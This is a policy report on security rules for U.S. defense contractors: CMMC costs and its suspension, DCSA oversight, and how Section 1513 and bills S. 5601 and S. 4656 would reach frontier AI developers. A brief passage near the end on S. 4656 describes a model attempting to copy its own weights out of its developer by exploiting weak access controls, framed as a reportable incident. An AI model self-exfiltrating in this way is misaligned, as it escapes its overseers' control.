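More recent information mostly concerns attempts, not confirmed thefts. DCSA (2026) announced in January that foreign intelligence services were systematically targeting cleared companies through routine business such as hiring and expert consultations. The accompanying report, *Targeting U.S. Technologies*, describes a significant shift from purely technical attacks to tactics aimed at people, with foreign adversaries increasingly using résumés and job solicitations.

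A foreign intelligence service can learn about a contractor's work by sending someone to apply for a job, even if the company doesn't hire them. In an interview for a post in a radar group, for example, the interviewer's questions may reveal which problems the group is trying to solve. If the company does hire the candidate, the service has someone inside who may eventually be eligible for a clearance. A service can also use a fake recruiter or consulting firm to contact an engineer who already has a clearance.

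Some of this shift may come from the way DCSA collects its data. It relies heavily on reports from cleared companies, which can notice a suspicious résumé but may miss an attack that exploits an unknown software flaw. If companies get better at spotting suspicious job applications, they will report more of them even if the number of applications doesn't rise. Reports of hacking would fall if a foreign intelligence service switched from clumsy attacks to skilled ones that companies didn't detect.

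States show no sign of giving up on hacking contractors. GAO notes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Intelligence Agency reported in 2025 that states were targeting defense companies for sensitive information. On the page announcing that it has suspended outside certification, the Department of War describes the attacks on its suppliers as "increasingly frequent and complex".

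According to GAO, DCSA carried out more than 4,600 security reviews of cleared companies in fiscal year 2025 and documented 815 security violations and over 1,000 open vulnerabilities. A violation is a failure to follow the manual that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information, while a vulnerability is a weakness in a company's security program that someone could exploit to get at classified information.

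ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* reports that nearly 60 percent of the violations were data spills, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system, as when an engineer pastes a Secret paragraph into an ordinary email. Most spills are probably mistakes, and the figures don't show whether a foreign intelligence service ever saw the information. But a spill moves a secret from a DCSA-authorized network to one that hackers can reach much more easily.

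Dividing 815 violations by 4,600 reviews does not give a failure rate, because companies report violations to DCSA between reviews and one facility can have several. By definition, the total counts only cases in which a contractor broke the rules, so it would not include a foreign intelligence service's theft of secrets from a company that had done everything right.

Defense Department guidance generally calls for a review of each facility every 12 or 18 months. With more than 12,500 cleared facilities, even the longer interval would require over 8,000 reviews a year, and DCSA did a little more than half that many. It may be sensible for the agency to spend less time on facilities that keep no classified material, but it probably has an incomplete view of how well companies follow the manual.

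### Why the known cases don't give a success rate

Known thefts are few relative to the hundreds of thousands of suppliers, but their number does not show whether the rules have worked or failed.

A company with better security tends to find more intruders, so it can look worse in the statistics. Suppose 100 suppliers meet all 110 requirements and 100 similar ones meet few of them. A foreign intelligence service breaks into 10 of the compliant suppliers and 20 of the others. The compliant suppliers keep good logs and discover 6 of their 10 intrusions, while the others discover only 4 of their 20. Judged by reported intrusions alone, compliance would seem to have made things worse, even though it halved the number of break-ins. In the Senate committee's survey, three companies found 32 intrusions and eight found none, which suggests that the problem is real.

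Comparing the years before and after 2016 has a similar flaw. The cyber clause required companies to report intrusions, so the government learned of more intrusions. Foreign hackers also improved in those years, and the companies moved many files to cloud services. A rise or fall in known thefts could have any of these causes.

Comparing defense contractors with companies outside the rules could make the rules look less effective than they are, because foreign intelligence services choose their targets. A service will send its best people after a company that designs submarines and may ignore one that makes office furniture. The companies with the strictest duties also attract the most capable attackers, so they could suffer more thefts than other companies even if the rules helped a great deal.

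The public also rarely learns of successful defenses. A contractor that blocks an intrusion has little to gain from announcing it, and the government may keep the case secret so that the attacker doesn't learn how it was caught. Some intelligence services presumably avoid well-defended companies altogether, which would be a success for the rules but would go unreported. Secrecy hides failures too, especially thefts of classified information, where even confirming that a particular document is missing could help the thief.

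#### The missing comparison between compliance and breaches

The Defense Department could study whether companies with high security scores have fewer serious intrusions better than outsiders could, because it has a database of the scores and the incident reports that the cyber clause requires. It has not published breach rates by compliance status.

Even if it did, the result would be hard to interpret, because many of the scores are companies' own assessments and audits have found some of them badly wrong. Outside certification would have shown more reliably who complied. The department has suspended it and so has lost, at least for now, the best chance to learn whether compliance reduces theft.

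In 2021 GAO criticized the Defense Department for planning CMMC without any measures of its results, such as reduced risk to sensitive information. The department can easily count certified companies, but that number will rise as the program grows, whether or not foreign intelligence services steal less. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation that it develop measures of the outcomes it wanted.

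GAO has since closed this recommendation as implemented, based on a plan the CMMC office wrote in March 2023. The office proposed mapping anonymized assessment results to individual NIST requirements to help judge how effective each one is. It also planned to track adoption, quality, capacity and cost. By March 2026 GAO considered the program's performance measures adequate and was more worried about the shortage of assessors.

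The plan to measure results is still some way from producing any. Assessment data can show that, say, 30 percent of companies fail the requirement for multifactor authentication. To learn whether multifactor authentication prevents theft, the department would have to connect those assessments with later intrusions, which it can't do with anonymized data unless someone keeps a way to link the records. It would also have to look equally hard for intrusions at companies that passed and companies that failed, or it would have the same problem as with the 100 suppliers above.

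There is a similar gap in the program for classified work. In 2019 DCSA began setting up a center to reduce risk and take some work off its regional offices. In all 12 focus groups GAO held with regional staff, participants said the center had too few people and did little to reduce risk. These staff may not be neutral, since the center took over some of their work. But DCSA could not answer them with evidence, because it had not comprehensively assessed the center or set goals for its outcomes.

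### Broken rules and rules that were too weak

The government should enforce its rules better if companies lose data because they ignore them, and change the rules if companies lose data despite following them. The public evidence is much better on losses caused by ignoring the rules than on losses that happen despite compliance.

| Case | Main rules at the time | What the public evidence shows about compliance |
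| --- | --- | --- |
| Su Bin, 2008–2014 | The 110 requirements did not yet exist | Not a test of the current rules |
| Transportation Command contractors, 2012–2013 | The command's own reporting requirement | Companies read the duty more narrowly than the command intended |
| Undersea warfare data, 2018 | The cyber clause | Unknown |
| Russian intrusions, 2020–2022 | The cyber clause | Hackers used weaknesses that the 110 requirements address |
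| Chi Mak, arrested 2005 | The classified program and export controls | The employee broke the law; vetting had not identified him as a risk |
| Snowden, 2013 | The classified program and the agency's own controls | The employee broke the rules; officials questioned his reinvestigation |

Evidence that companies break the rules comes from several independent sources. Besides the 815 violations at cleared facilities, the Defense Department's inspector general found in 2022 that all 10 research contractors it reviewed were violating the NIST requirements, according to CSIS. Fraud settlements and government audits provide further evidence of violations. None of these sources covers a random sample of contractors, but the contractors they cover are probably not the only ones with poor security.

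The violations did not necessarily cause the thefts. The inspector general's review, for instance, found that companies had weak security, not that they had lost data. The link is more direct in the Russian cases, where the hackers got in through weak passwords and unpatched flaws. Even there, a determined intelligence service might have tried another way in if one had been blocked. Full compliance would probably have stopped some of the intrusions and delayed others, but the advisory doesn't contain enough information for a more precise estimate.

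There is no well-documented public case of a foreign intelligence service stealing data from a contractor after independent assessors confirmed that the contractor met all 110 requirements. This is weak evidence that the requirements are enough, because few companies have gone through such an assessment and the department would have good reasons not to publicize a theft from one of them. The argument that the requirements are too weak to stop the best attackers therefore still rests mainly on the design of the requirements and on expert judgment, such as RAND's decision to place them at SL3.

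The strictest rules, those for classified systems, may have worked better. The publicly known hacking cases mostly involve unclassified networks, even when the victims were cleared contractors that also held classified files. One explanation is that separate, government-authorized systems keep hackers out. The F-35 thefts of the 2000s fit this explanation, since the intruders took terabytes from contractors' networks but apparently could not reach the computers that had no internet connection.

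The other explanation is secrecy. Su Bin described one set of stolen documents, which prosecutors called only "Project A", as the most highly classified US military material his group had seen. He was trying to impress his customers and may have exaggerated, but if he was right, at least one theft went well beyond ordinary unclassified files. Isolating the classified network also did not stop Snowden, who had permission to use it and copied files from it.

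## What compliance costs and who pays

A contractor pays both to protect its network and to show the government that it has done so. People often confuse these two costs when they argue about the price of CMMC, but the suspension of outside certification affected only the cost of showing compliance. The Defense Department's estimates for Level 2 also cover only that cost, so they look low to a company that has none of the required protections in place.

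### The Defense Department's estimates

In its 2024 CMMC rule, the Department of Defense estimated costs separately for small and larger firms. The Level 2 figures cover three years and include the annual affirmations.

| Cost | Small firm | Larger firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 2 self-assessment | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2 certification by a private assessor | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3 security measures, one-time | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
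| Level 3 security measures, each year | $490,000 | $4.12 million |

Most of the cost of certification is the company's own work. CSIS estimates that the first assessment and affirmation cost a small company about $102,000. Roughly $31,000 of that goes to the assessor, and the other $71,000 or so covers tasks such as writing documents, collecting evidence and sitting through interviews. Two more annual affirmations bring the total to $104,670.

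A larger firm pays only about an eighth more than a small one for certification. Both have to produce evidence on the same 110 requirements.

The Level 2 estimates leave out the cost of the security measures themselves. The department reasoned that certification would not add to that cost, because contractors with CUI had been required to have those measures since the end of 2017. This is a fair way to judge a new rule. Otherwise the department would count the same firewall as a cost of both the cyber clause and CMMC, and certification would appear to cost the most for the companies that had ignored the clause longest.

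But the estimates are a poor guide for an owner considering a first bid on defense work. That owner may have to buy encryption and new login tools, and perhaps build a separate network for CUI. The company then has to pay every year for software licenses, cloud hosting, monitoring and staff. CSIS notes that fixing a weak network can cost more than the assessment.

### Where the $487,970 figure comes from

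A widely quoted figure puts the cost of Level 2 compliance for a small business at $487,970 over three years. DoD Industry Advisor's *CMMC Will Lock Small Business Out of DoD Contracts by 2028* attributes this estimate to the Defense Department itself.

The department's rule does not contain that estimate. The figure appears to combine numbers from two different rules. In January 2025 the government proposed a rule that would apply CUI requirements to contractors across all federal agencies. It estimated that a small business would spend $175,700 on those requirements in the first year and $103,800 in each later year. Someone seems to have added three years of these costs to the department's estimate for certification:

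$175,700 + $103,800 + $103,800 + $104,670 = $487,970

The sum matches the figure to the dollar, so it is almost certainly the source. The figure is a reasonable rough estimate for a small company that has none of the measures in place and needs a certificate. It greatly overstates what CMMC adds for a company already following the cyber clause, because the first $383,300 covers security requirements that a defense contractor with CUI must meet with or without CMMC.

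The Small Business Administration published higher estimates on the day the department suspended certification. SBA (2026) estimated that total compliance costs could reach about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself.

| Estimate for a small firm | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Department | $104,670 | Certification and affirmations over three years |
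| Quote to a five-person company | Just under $200,000 | Preparation, outside assessor and any fixes needed to pass |
| Sum of two federal rules | $487,970 | Security measures and certification over three years |
| SBA, self-assessed | About $388,600 | Total compliance, upper estimate |
| SBA, certified | About $593,800 | Total compliance, upper estimate |

Lyndon Lattie described the quote to a House subcommittee in November 2026, according to MeriTalk. It works out to almost $40,000 per employee. It is the only figure in the table from a particular company, and because it is a quote, the final bill could have been higher or lower.

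By the SBA's two figures, a firm that only had to assess itself would still face about two-thirds of the maximum cost, so suspending certification leaves most of the burden in place. The gap between the two figures is about $205,000, three times the gap of about $67,000 in the department's estimates. The SBA's announcement does not break down its totals, so it is hard to tell which agency is closer to the actual cost.

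### The price of moving toward state attackers

The department did include the cost of security measures in its Level 3 estimates, because the cyber clause had never required that level's 24 extra measures against advanced persistent threats.

If the yearly costs begin in the first year, these measures would cost a small firm $4.17 million over three years and a larger firm $33.46 million. The small firm's cost is about 11 times the $383,300 that the proposed federal rule implies for the ordinary CUI requirements over the same period. Different agencies made the two estimates, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that the first serious step toward defending against state attackers costs far more than all the security measures before it.

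Level 3 is expensive mainly because it requires people as well as equipment. A company can buy multifactor authentication for a modest fee per employee, and the software mostly runs by itself. A security operations center needs someone available to respond at any hour, and searching for hidden intruders takes analysts who can recognize a skilled attacker's traces. A small firm needs much the same skills as a big one but has less revenue to pay for them. It can share the cost with other firms by hiring an outside provider, but a foreign intelligence service might then attack the provider too.

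Even these sums don't buy protection against the best attackers, since RAND rated CMMC Level 3 at only SL3. The estimates are best read as the minimum price of starting to defend against states. They are also forecasts, and because of the suspension, companies won't soon have actual costs to compare them with.

### Whether firms are leaving defense work

The SBA said that the pressures of CMMC had "caused many firms to leave or consider leaving" defense work. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that costs, a shortage of assessors and complex timetables were "actively forcing innovative new entrants and small businesses to opt out", according to MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms*.

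The SBA's announcement gives no count of the firms that left, and it groups them with firms that only considered leaving, a very different outcome for the military. The agency heard from companies on a tour of manufacturers and through a hotline for complaints about regulation. These are good ways to learn what bothers people, but a company that finds the rules tolerable has little reason to call the hotline.

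The evidence on costs was thin too. In February 2026, the Small Business Administration's independent Office of Advocacy was still asking small businesses how much certification had cost them, in *Department of War Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2026), its notice for a roundtable in March.

The SBA also warned that more than 120,000 small businesses would have had to seek compliance through a system with only about 100 approved assessors. The queue would have been shorter than those figures suggest, because many of these businesses could have assessed themselves. CSIS reports that the department expected most small firms to need only Level 1, which never involves an outside assessor.

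The number of companies supplying the Defense Department has fallen significantly since fiscal year 2010, according to a Bloomberg analysis that Schwartz (2026) cited in June testimony to Congress. CMMC can't have caused most of that decline, because the department did not start putting it into contracts until November 2025. The number of companies supplying civilian agencies, where CMMC does not apply, also fell significantly. Something broader has been driving suppliers away from government work, though CMMC could have made the decline worse.

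Redspin's summer 2026 survey, reported by MeriTalk, offers weak evidence that contractors were not leaving the defense market in large numbers. After the suspension, 20.3 percent of respondents had paused their spending on certification and 3.1 percent had reduced it. For each type of security technology or activity in the survey, at least three-quarters of respondents reported no change in spending. If certification had been close to driving most of these companies out, more of them would presumably have stopped paying for it once they could. But Redspin surveyed only companies that were still in the market, so its results exclude any that had already left.

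Allison Giddens, the manufacturer who testified alongside Lattie, gave the most specific warning about lost suppliers. She told the subcommittee that the military could lose manufacturing skills that are already scarce if specialists such as heat treatment shops can't meet the requirements. A small shop that gets only a few percent of its income from defense could stop taking defense orders without telling anyone, and the department might learn of it only when a prime contractor couldn't find a replacement.

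The department could use its existing records to check whether companies that handle CUI stopped bidding at a higher rate after November 2025 than similar companies that don't handle it. It is reasonable to believe that CMMC has driven some firms away, but there is no good public estimate yet of how many.

### The cost of classified work

Cleared contractors pay for security officers, safes, alarms, training and separate computer systems. The government pays for their staff's background investigations, which would otherwise be a major expense.

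The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the government's classification system, published annual estimates of industry's costs under the NISP during the 2010s. They ranged from roughly $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. That would average about $80,000 to $120,000 for each of today's roughly 12,500 cleared facilities, but costs vary widely. A consulting firm whose staff read classified documents only at a government office needs little equipment of its own, while a shipyard that builds submarines needs guards, secure workshops and several classified networks.

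These estimates are old and predate the 2020 version of the manual. They also cover only what companies spent on security, not the business they lost while waiting for a clearance or for approval of a foreign investor. For a young company with one promising product, that delay could easily cost more than the security measures.

### Who pays

Who pays depends largely on the type of contract. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays a company's allowable costs plus a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, the company pays any costs above a price agreed in advance.

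A company with cost-reimbursement contracts can charge some security costs directly to a contract or put them into overhead, the shared costs that it spreads across all its work. Suppose a company spends $150,000 a year on security and spreads it evenly over its sales. If 80 percent of those sales come from cost-reimbursement defense contracts, it can recover about $120,000 from the government. If the share is only 5 percent, it recovers $7,500 and has to take the other $142,500 out of its profits or charge it to commercial customers, who may see no reason to pay for security that the defense work requires.

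During the CMMC rulemaking, companies asked the department to confirm that it would reimburse the cost of reassessments and recertification, but it declined, according to CSIS. A company with a cost-reimbursement contract may still be able to charge these costs, but it has to document them and show that the contract permits them.

Most small businesses don't have this option. Major Clark, a senior official at the SBA's advocacy office, said in 2024 that most small-business contracts are fixed-price, so the firms can't necessarily recover their compliance costs, Federal News Network reported. Fixed-price contracts will probably become more common. An executive order of April 2026 made them the default for federal agencies, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting*. In September the Defense Department said that cost-reimbursement contracts were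 still appropriate for research and development of major systems, but should otherwise be the exception. Large prime contractors lead most of that work, so the firms best able to afford security may also find it easiest to get reimbursed for it.

A fixed-price contractor can still include security in its next bid. If all its competitors have the same costs, prices rise and taxpayers pay. But suppose two machine shops would each bid $1 million for a contract, and one adds $50,000 for security while the other ignores the requirements and posts a false score. The honest shop's bid is 5 percent higher, so it may lose. Outside certification would have made the false score harder to get away with. Contracts lost this way are a cost of self-assessment that none of the estimates include, and the companies that follow the rules bear it.

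New companies have to pay for compliance before they win any defense work. An established supplier has already paid for its network and may have recovered part of the cost through earlier contracts, so it can bid less than an equally efficient newcomer.

Prime contractors can also push costs down to their suppliers. CSIS reports that some primes require Level 2 from subcontractors that don't currently need CUI, in case the primes have to share some later. The subcontractor pays for this precaution, so it costs the prime little. The suspension hasn't necessarily ended such demands. In Redspin's survey, only 10.6 percent of subcontractors said their primes had paused CMMC requirements, and 76.6 percent had heard nothing from them about it.

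#### Proposals to share the cost

Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon have programs that let companies use grants to pay for CMMC compliance. CSIS suggests that the SBA could offer ten-year loans for the one-time costs. Companies would repay the loans through their contract prices or have them forgiven if they met performance targets. This would help a company that can afford security over ten years but not all at once. It would help less if the company expects only a little defense work, since it would still have to repay most of the money.

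Lattie and another witness at the November hearing proposed secure online workspaces, where suppliers could view and use sensitive files without building their own systems to store them. Many firms could then share the cost of one well-protected system. Giddens agreed that this could reduce how much information companies keep, but pointed out that machinists would still need printed drawings on the shop floor. A foreign intelligence service that broke into a shared workspace could reach many suppliers' files at once, so the workspace would be a very attractive target and would need much better security than the networks it replaced.

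### The same bill at two companies

Compliance would take a much smaller share of revenue at a frontier AI developer than at a small defense supplier. The table compares a supplier with $5 million in annual revenue to an AI developer with $50 billion, a round figure consistent with the tens of billions of dollars in annualized revenue that the largest developers had in 2026. It divides the department's cost estimates, for small firms in the first column and larger firms in the second, by three years of revenue.

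| Three-year cost | Supplier with $5 million a year | AI developer with $50 billion a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 2 certification | $104,670 (0.7%) | $117,768 (less than 0.0001%) |
| Level 3 security measures | $4.17 million (28%) | $33.46 million (0.02%) |

The supplier could probably afford the certificate alone. If it also had to build its security measures from nothing, the estimated cost of $487,970 would be 3.3 percent of its revenue, which could be a large part of its profit. The burden is heavier for a firm that does little defense work. If only a tenth of the supplier's sales came from defense, the same cost would equal about a third of its defense revenue, and the owner might sensibly decide to drop its defense customers.

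Level 3 would cost the supplier more than a quarter of its revenue, which few companies could survive without help. By the department's estimate, it would cost the AI developer about 0.02 percent of revenue. Even if that estimate were 100 times too low, the cost would be only about 2 percent.

That allowance for error is necessary because the department estimated the cost of securing contractors' ordinary unclassified networks, not of protecting model weights across several huge data centers. Comparing the cost with revenue also makes it look easier to afford than it is for a company that spends most of its revenue on computing. A younger developer with revenue of $500 million a year would pay about 2 percent of it even if the Level 3 estimate were exactly right, and some developers train large models before they have much revenue. Still, a large AI developer could not plausibly claim to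 be unable to afford the measures the government asks of its most sensitive unclassified suppliers.

### What the sum leaves out

For an AI developer, the larger costs would probably come from changes to how it works. The Defense Department's estimates cover equipment, staff and services, but not the research a company fails to do because security slows it down.

If new controls took two hours from each researcher's 40-hour week, mostly in waiting for approval to use software or access data, a developer with 500 researchers would lose the work of 25 people. At $1 million a year per researcher, which is plausible for scarce AI talent, the lost time would be worth $25 million a year, more than twice the $11.2 million a year that the Level 3 measures would cost. The delay could matter more than the wages if a competitor without these controls released its model first.

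Isolated computing could be much more expensive. An AI developer normally moves work between data centers and rents extra capacity as needed. If it had to train its best models on a completely isolated network, as RAND's benchmark for SL5 requires, some of its chips would sit idle while work queued elsewhere. If the developer spent $20 billion a year on computing and isolation wasted 5 percent of it, the loss would be $1 billion a year, about 90 times the cost of the Level 3 measures. The true share could be higher or lower, since nobody has run a frontier AI company this way, but even a small loss would exceed every official estimate of compliance costs.

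The cost of hiring limits is harder to estimate. Noncitizens rarely get access to classified work, and any access they get is limited. If the same rule applied to model weights, an AI developer might have to move some of its best researchers to less important projects or lose them to a competitor. Spending more on security would not solve this, because eligibility would depend on citizenship, not on how well the company supervises its staff. Vetting would also delay eligible hires. A developer that hires 600 people a year and waits three months for each clearance would lose 150 person-years of work annually, unless it could give them useful tasks in the meantime.

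## Which AI developers the defense rules already reach, and bills that would extend them

AI developers that sell to the Defense Department have the same security duties as its other contractors. Those duties depend on what government information a company holds, not on how much a foreign intelligence service would want the company's own technology. A frontier AI developer's most valuable possession is the weights of its best model, which usually contain no government information. It can therefore have a large military contract and still decide for itself how well to protect them. A law enacted in December 2025 orders the department to change this for the AI systems it buys, and several bills in Congress would add reporting duties.

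### A developer with a $200 million contract

In 2025 the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies, according to the news site The Vanguard USA (2026). Suppose a developer with one of these contracts adapts its model to help military planners, runs it as a cloud service for unclassified users, and installs a copy on classified computers at its own cleared site.

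The developer's duties depend first on the type of agreement. The department made its $200 million award to OpenAI through an "other transaction", a flexible agreement that agencies often use for prototypes. The general purchasing rules and their defense supplement do not automatically apply to other transactions, so a developer must follow the cyber clause only if its agreement includes it. The table below assumes that the agreement includes the clause.

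| System | What it holds | Rules that apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office network for managing the contract | Federal contract information | The 15 basic requirements; CMMC Level 1 |
| Workspace for adapting the model to military documents | CUI | The cyber clause and its 110 requirements; CMMC Level 2 |
| Cloud service for unclassified military users | The department's data | A separate clause on cloud services |
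| Computers at the cleared site | Secret documents and a copy of the model | The NISP |
| Main training cluster | Commercial training data and the original weights | None of these |

The rules do not cover the main training cluster because it holds no government information. The cyber clause, CMMC and DCSA's approval of computers apply only to systems that handle protected information. The developer trained its model on web pages, licensed books and computer code, probably before it had a defense contract.

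The weights of a general-purpose model that the company sells to the public would not normally count as CUI, so they fall outside the definition of covered defense information, even though the company uses them to carry out the contract.

As a result, the same weights can be much better protected in one place than in another. The copy at the cleared site is on a system that DCSA has authorized, and only cleared staff can use it. The original is on a commercial cluster that many more employees may be able to reach. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the model would presumably try to steal the original.

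The cyber clause would apply to the main cluster if the developer put military documents containing CUI there, for example to train the model further. It might then cover the new weights too, because models can memorize passages from their training data. A developer can avoid this by doing all such work on a small separate system. That is good practice for protecting the documents, but it also keeps the cluster with the original weights outside the rules.

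The rules for classified work reach somewhat further, because they also cover the company's owners and staff. The developer must disclose its foreign ties, including foreign shareholders who have no interest in its military work. An engineer with a clearance must report foreign contacts and travel, even if she works mostly on commercial models. A colleague without a clearance has no such duty but may have the same access to the weights. If a fake recruiter contacts them both, the government may hear about only one approach.

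If hackers copy the original weights from the training cluster without reaching a system with covered information or disrupting operationally critical support, the cyber clause does not require the developer to report the theft. The department could therefore keep using the model for military planning without knowing that a foreign intelligence service had a copy to study for weaknesses.

### Section 1513: security for AI the department buys

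Congress addressed part of this problem in Section 1513 of the fiscal year 2026 defense authorization act, the yearly law that sets defense policy. The section directs the department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and then require contractors to follow it. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

The section defines an AI system to include everything involved in developing and deploying it: the source code, model weights, training data, evaluation software, and details of the methods and algorithms. The framework could therefore apply to the original weights on the training cluster, even if the cluster has never held a government document.

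The framework must address insider threats, counterfeit parts, tampering, the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the data a model learns from. Except for data poisoning, these are mostly the same dangers that the rules for classified work address. The framework must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

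Section 1513 requires security proportional to the harm that would follow if someone stole or tampered with the technology, whereas the cyber clause sets the same minimum for every company with covered information. Section 1513 also directs the department to prioritize the most capable AI systems that attackers may want most. For these, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of "national security systems", a more ambitious goal than CMMC Level 3. The legal term covers government computers used in intelligence, military command and weapons.

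The requirements would bind any organization that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI under a "contract or other agreement" with the department. This wording appears to include other transactions, so the requirements would apply even if a developer's deal was not an ordinary procurement contract.

But the section covers only AI systems that the department has acquired. Suppose the developer sells the department its current model while training a much more capable one. The new model may be the one a thief wants most, but its weights would fall outside the definition until the department acquired it, which could be months after a foreign intelligence service first had a chance to steal them. The developer might still have to protect methods and code that both models share, and in practice it would probably train both on the same cluster.

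#### How the department must weigh the cost

In writing the requirements, the department must consider their costs and benefits for itself and for US national security and technological leadership. Specifically, it must weigh slower AI development against reduced security risks. It must also tailor the requirements to what each contractor does, so a company that only stores a model need not have the same duties as the one that trained it.

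The law leaves this weighing to the department, which could conclude that losing the weights to a rival state would do more damage than a delay of several months, or conclude the opposite and require very little. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) expect the department to favor speed, citing an AI strategy memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026. The memo included the phrase "speed wins" and treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. It is only indirect evidence about security rules, because alignment concerns whether a model behaves as its users intend, not whether someone can steal it.

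A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to review and update their purchasing processes so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. Rushing to sign up several vendors may make it harder for them to insist on expensive security.

#### The framework and the CMMC suspension

Section 1513 is law, but it sets no deadline for the framework or the contract requirements, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes. Its only fixed date was June 16, 2026, when the department was due to give Congress a progress update. In July, Basumallik and colleagues still described the framework as something to watch for, and warned that Congress might have to be "dogged" in reviewing the update. The department does not have to publish the update, so companies may learn little until it proposes new contract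 terms.

Those terms could take years to appear in contracts. Congress called for what became CMMC in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, according to Crowell & Moring, and the department first put the requirements into contracts in November 2025. If Section 1513 took equally long, its requirements would first appear in AI developers' contracts in late 2031.

To the maximum extent feasible, the department must draw on NIST's security publications and implement the framework as an extension of its existing cybersecurity programs, including CMMC. CMMC Level 3, which uses government assessors, was the natural place to add AI measures, but the department has suspended it. A developer's self-assessment score would be weak evidence that it could protect model weights from a leading intelligence agency.

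The suspension did not change Section 1513. The words "to the maximum extent feasible" allow the department to build the framework without CMMC, and the section lets it amend its contract rules "or take other similar action". For example, the department could write the AI requirements directly into its agreements with a few large developers and send government assessors to check them. This would be far easier than certifying thousands of machine shops. But officials now have a plausible reason to wait until they decide what will replace the suspended parts of CMMC.

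### Section 6601: advice from the NSA

Section 6601 of the same act, also law, directs the head of the National Security Agency to develop guidance for defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation-states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The agency is to do this by identifying vulnerabilities in cybersecurity and in the AI supply chain.

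The NSA is well suited to this task because it both breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones. It may know of attack methods that a developer's own security team has never seen. But some of that knowledge is classified, and a public guide could reveal to foreign intelligence services which of their techniques the agency has noticed. The most useful advice might therefore reach only developers with staff who hold security clearances.

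NSA guidance could help any developer, including one that sells nothing to the government, but following it would be voluntary. Section 1513 will eventually create binding security duties, but only for defense contractors.

Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a separate bill, the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act. According to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*, it would direct the NSA to find vulnerabilities in advanced AI and issue guidance against foreign theft, sabotage and espionage. Section 6601 already assigns the NSA most of this work, so the bill would probably change little for developers.

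### Bills on reporting and insider threats

Two Senate bills would require AI contractors to tell the department about threats to their models, while a House amendment would only offer advice. None of the three was written to cover the whole AI industry.

#### S. 5601

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, on September 29, 2026. The Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. According to The Vanguard USA, a company would have to meet two tests before the bill applied to it:

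- It has, or is seeking, defense contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or services that use them.
- It spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the three years before the contract, or it uses a model from a company that did.

The developer with the $200 million contract would almost certainly meet both tests. So would a software company with $120 million in defense contracts for a product built on that developer's model, even if it did little AI research. A frontier developer with only $90 million in such contracts would not qualify, however valuable its weights were. The 2025 contracts were worth "up to" $200 million, so coverage might depend on whether the department counted the maximum value or the amount it had committed to spend.

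The department would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue regulations requiring these companies to report how they vet staff, control access, guard against insider threats, secure their supply chains, and prevent theft of or tampering with their models. They would also have to report known or suspected espionage, theft, sabotage and other material incidents affecting the security of their models. A company would submit this information with its bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. If it learned of anything that posed an acute national security risk, it would have 72 hours to notify the department, which would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees.

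The bill would require developers to disclose their security practices, but not to reach a particular level of security. A developer could truthfully report that it barely vets its researchers, and the bill itself would not require it to do more. The department would at least know about the weakness and could buy from another developer. Frequent recertification could also make false statements riskier. Over a three-year contract, a developer would certify its security at least 12 times, compared with three annual affirmations under CMMC. A knowingly false certification that affected payment could lead to a suit under the False Claims Act.

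#### S. 4656

Gillibrand had introduced a broader bill, S. 4656, on June 2, 2026. According to The Vanguard USA, DefenseScoop reported that the notification system in S. 5601 grew out of that bill. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) sets no minimum contract value or research budget for coverage. It would cover any company that develops or provides a "frontier" model for the department, and the defense secretary would decide which models count. Like Section 1513, it applies to other agreements as well as contracts.

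The bill gives much more detail about what companies must report and when.

| Type of incident | Deadline for first report |
| --- | --- |
| Theft of model weights, or credible evidence of an attempt | 72 hours after discovery |
| Attempts by a foreign adversary to get sensitive AI information, including through insiders | 72 hours |
| A supply chain compromise that could affect a model the department uses | 72 hours |
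| Poisoned training data or unauthorized changes to a model | 72 hours |
| A serious vulnerability that could let someone steal, alter or misuse a model | 7 days |
| Worrying behavior by the model itself that the company had not disclosed | 7 days |

The first category includes attempts by a model to copy its own weights out of the company when no human is trying to steal them. A foreign intelligence service and a malfunctioning model could exploit some of the same weak access controls, so it makes sense to require reports of attempts by either.

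The deadlines overlap in one case because the definition of weight theft also includes credible evidence of "material vulnerabilities" related to such theft. If a developer found a flaw that would let an outsider copy its weights, it could have either 72 hours or seven days to report it. The bill would require the department to issue guidance with examples of reportable incidents, which might clarify which deadline applies. Until then, a cautious company would use the shorter one.

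S. 4656 would cover models that Section 1513 does not. A contractor would have to report incidents involving any AI model it developed, trained or hosted, not just those it sold to the department. Suppose a researcher copies the weights of an unreleased model onto a personal drive and takes it abroad. The cyber clause would not require a report, because the weights contain no covered information. Section 1513 would not apply, because the department had not acquired the model. S. 4656 would require the developer to report the theft within 72 hours of discovering it.

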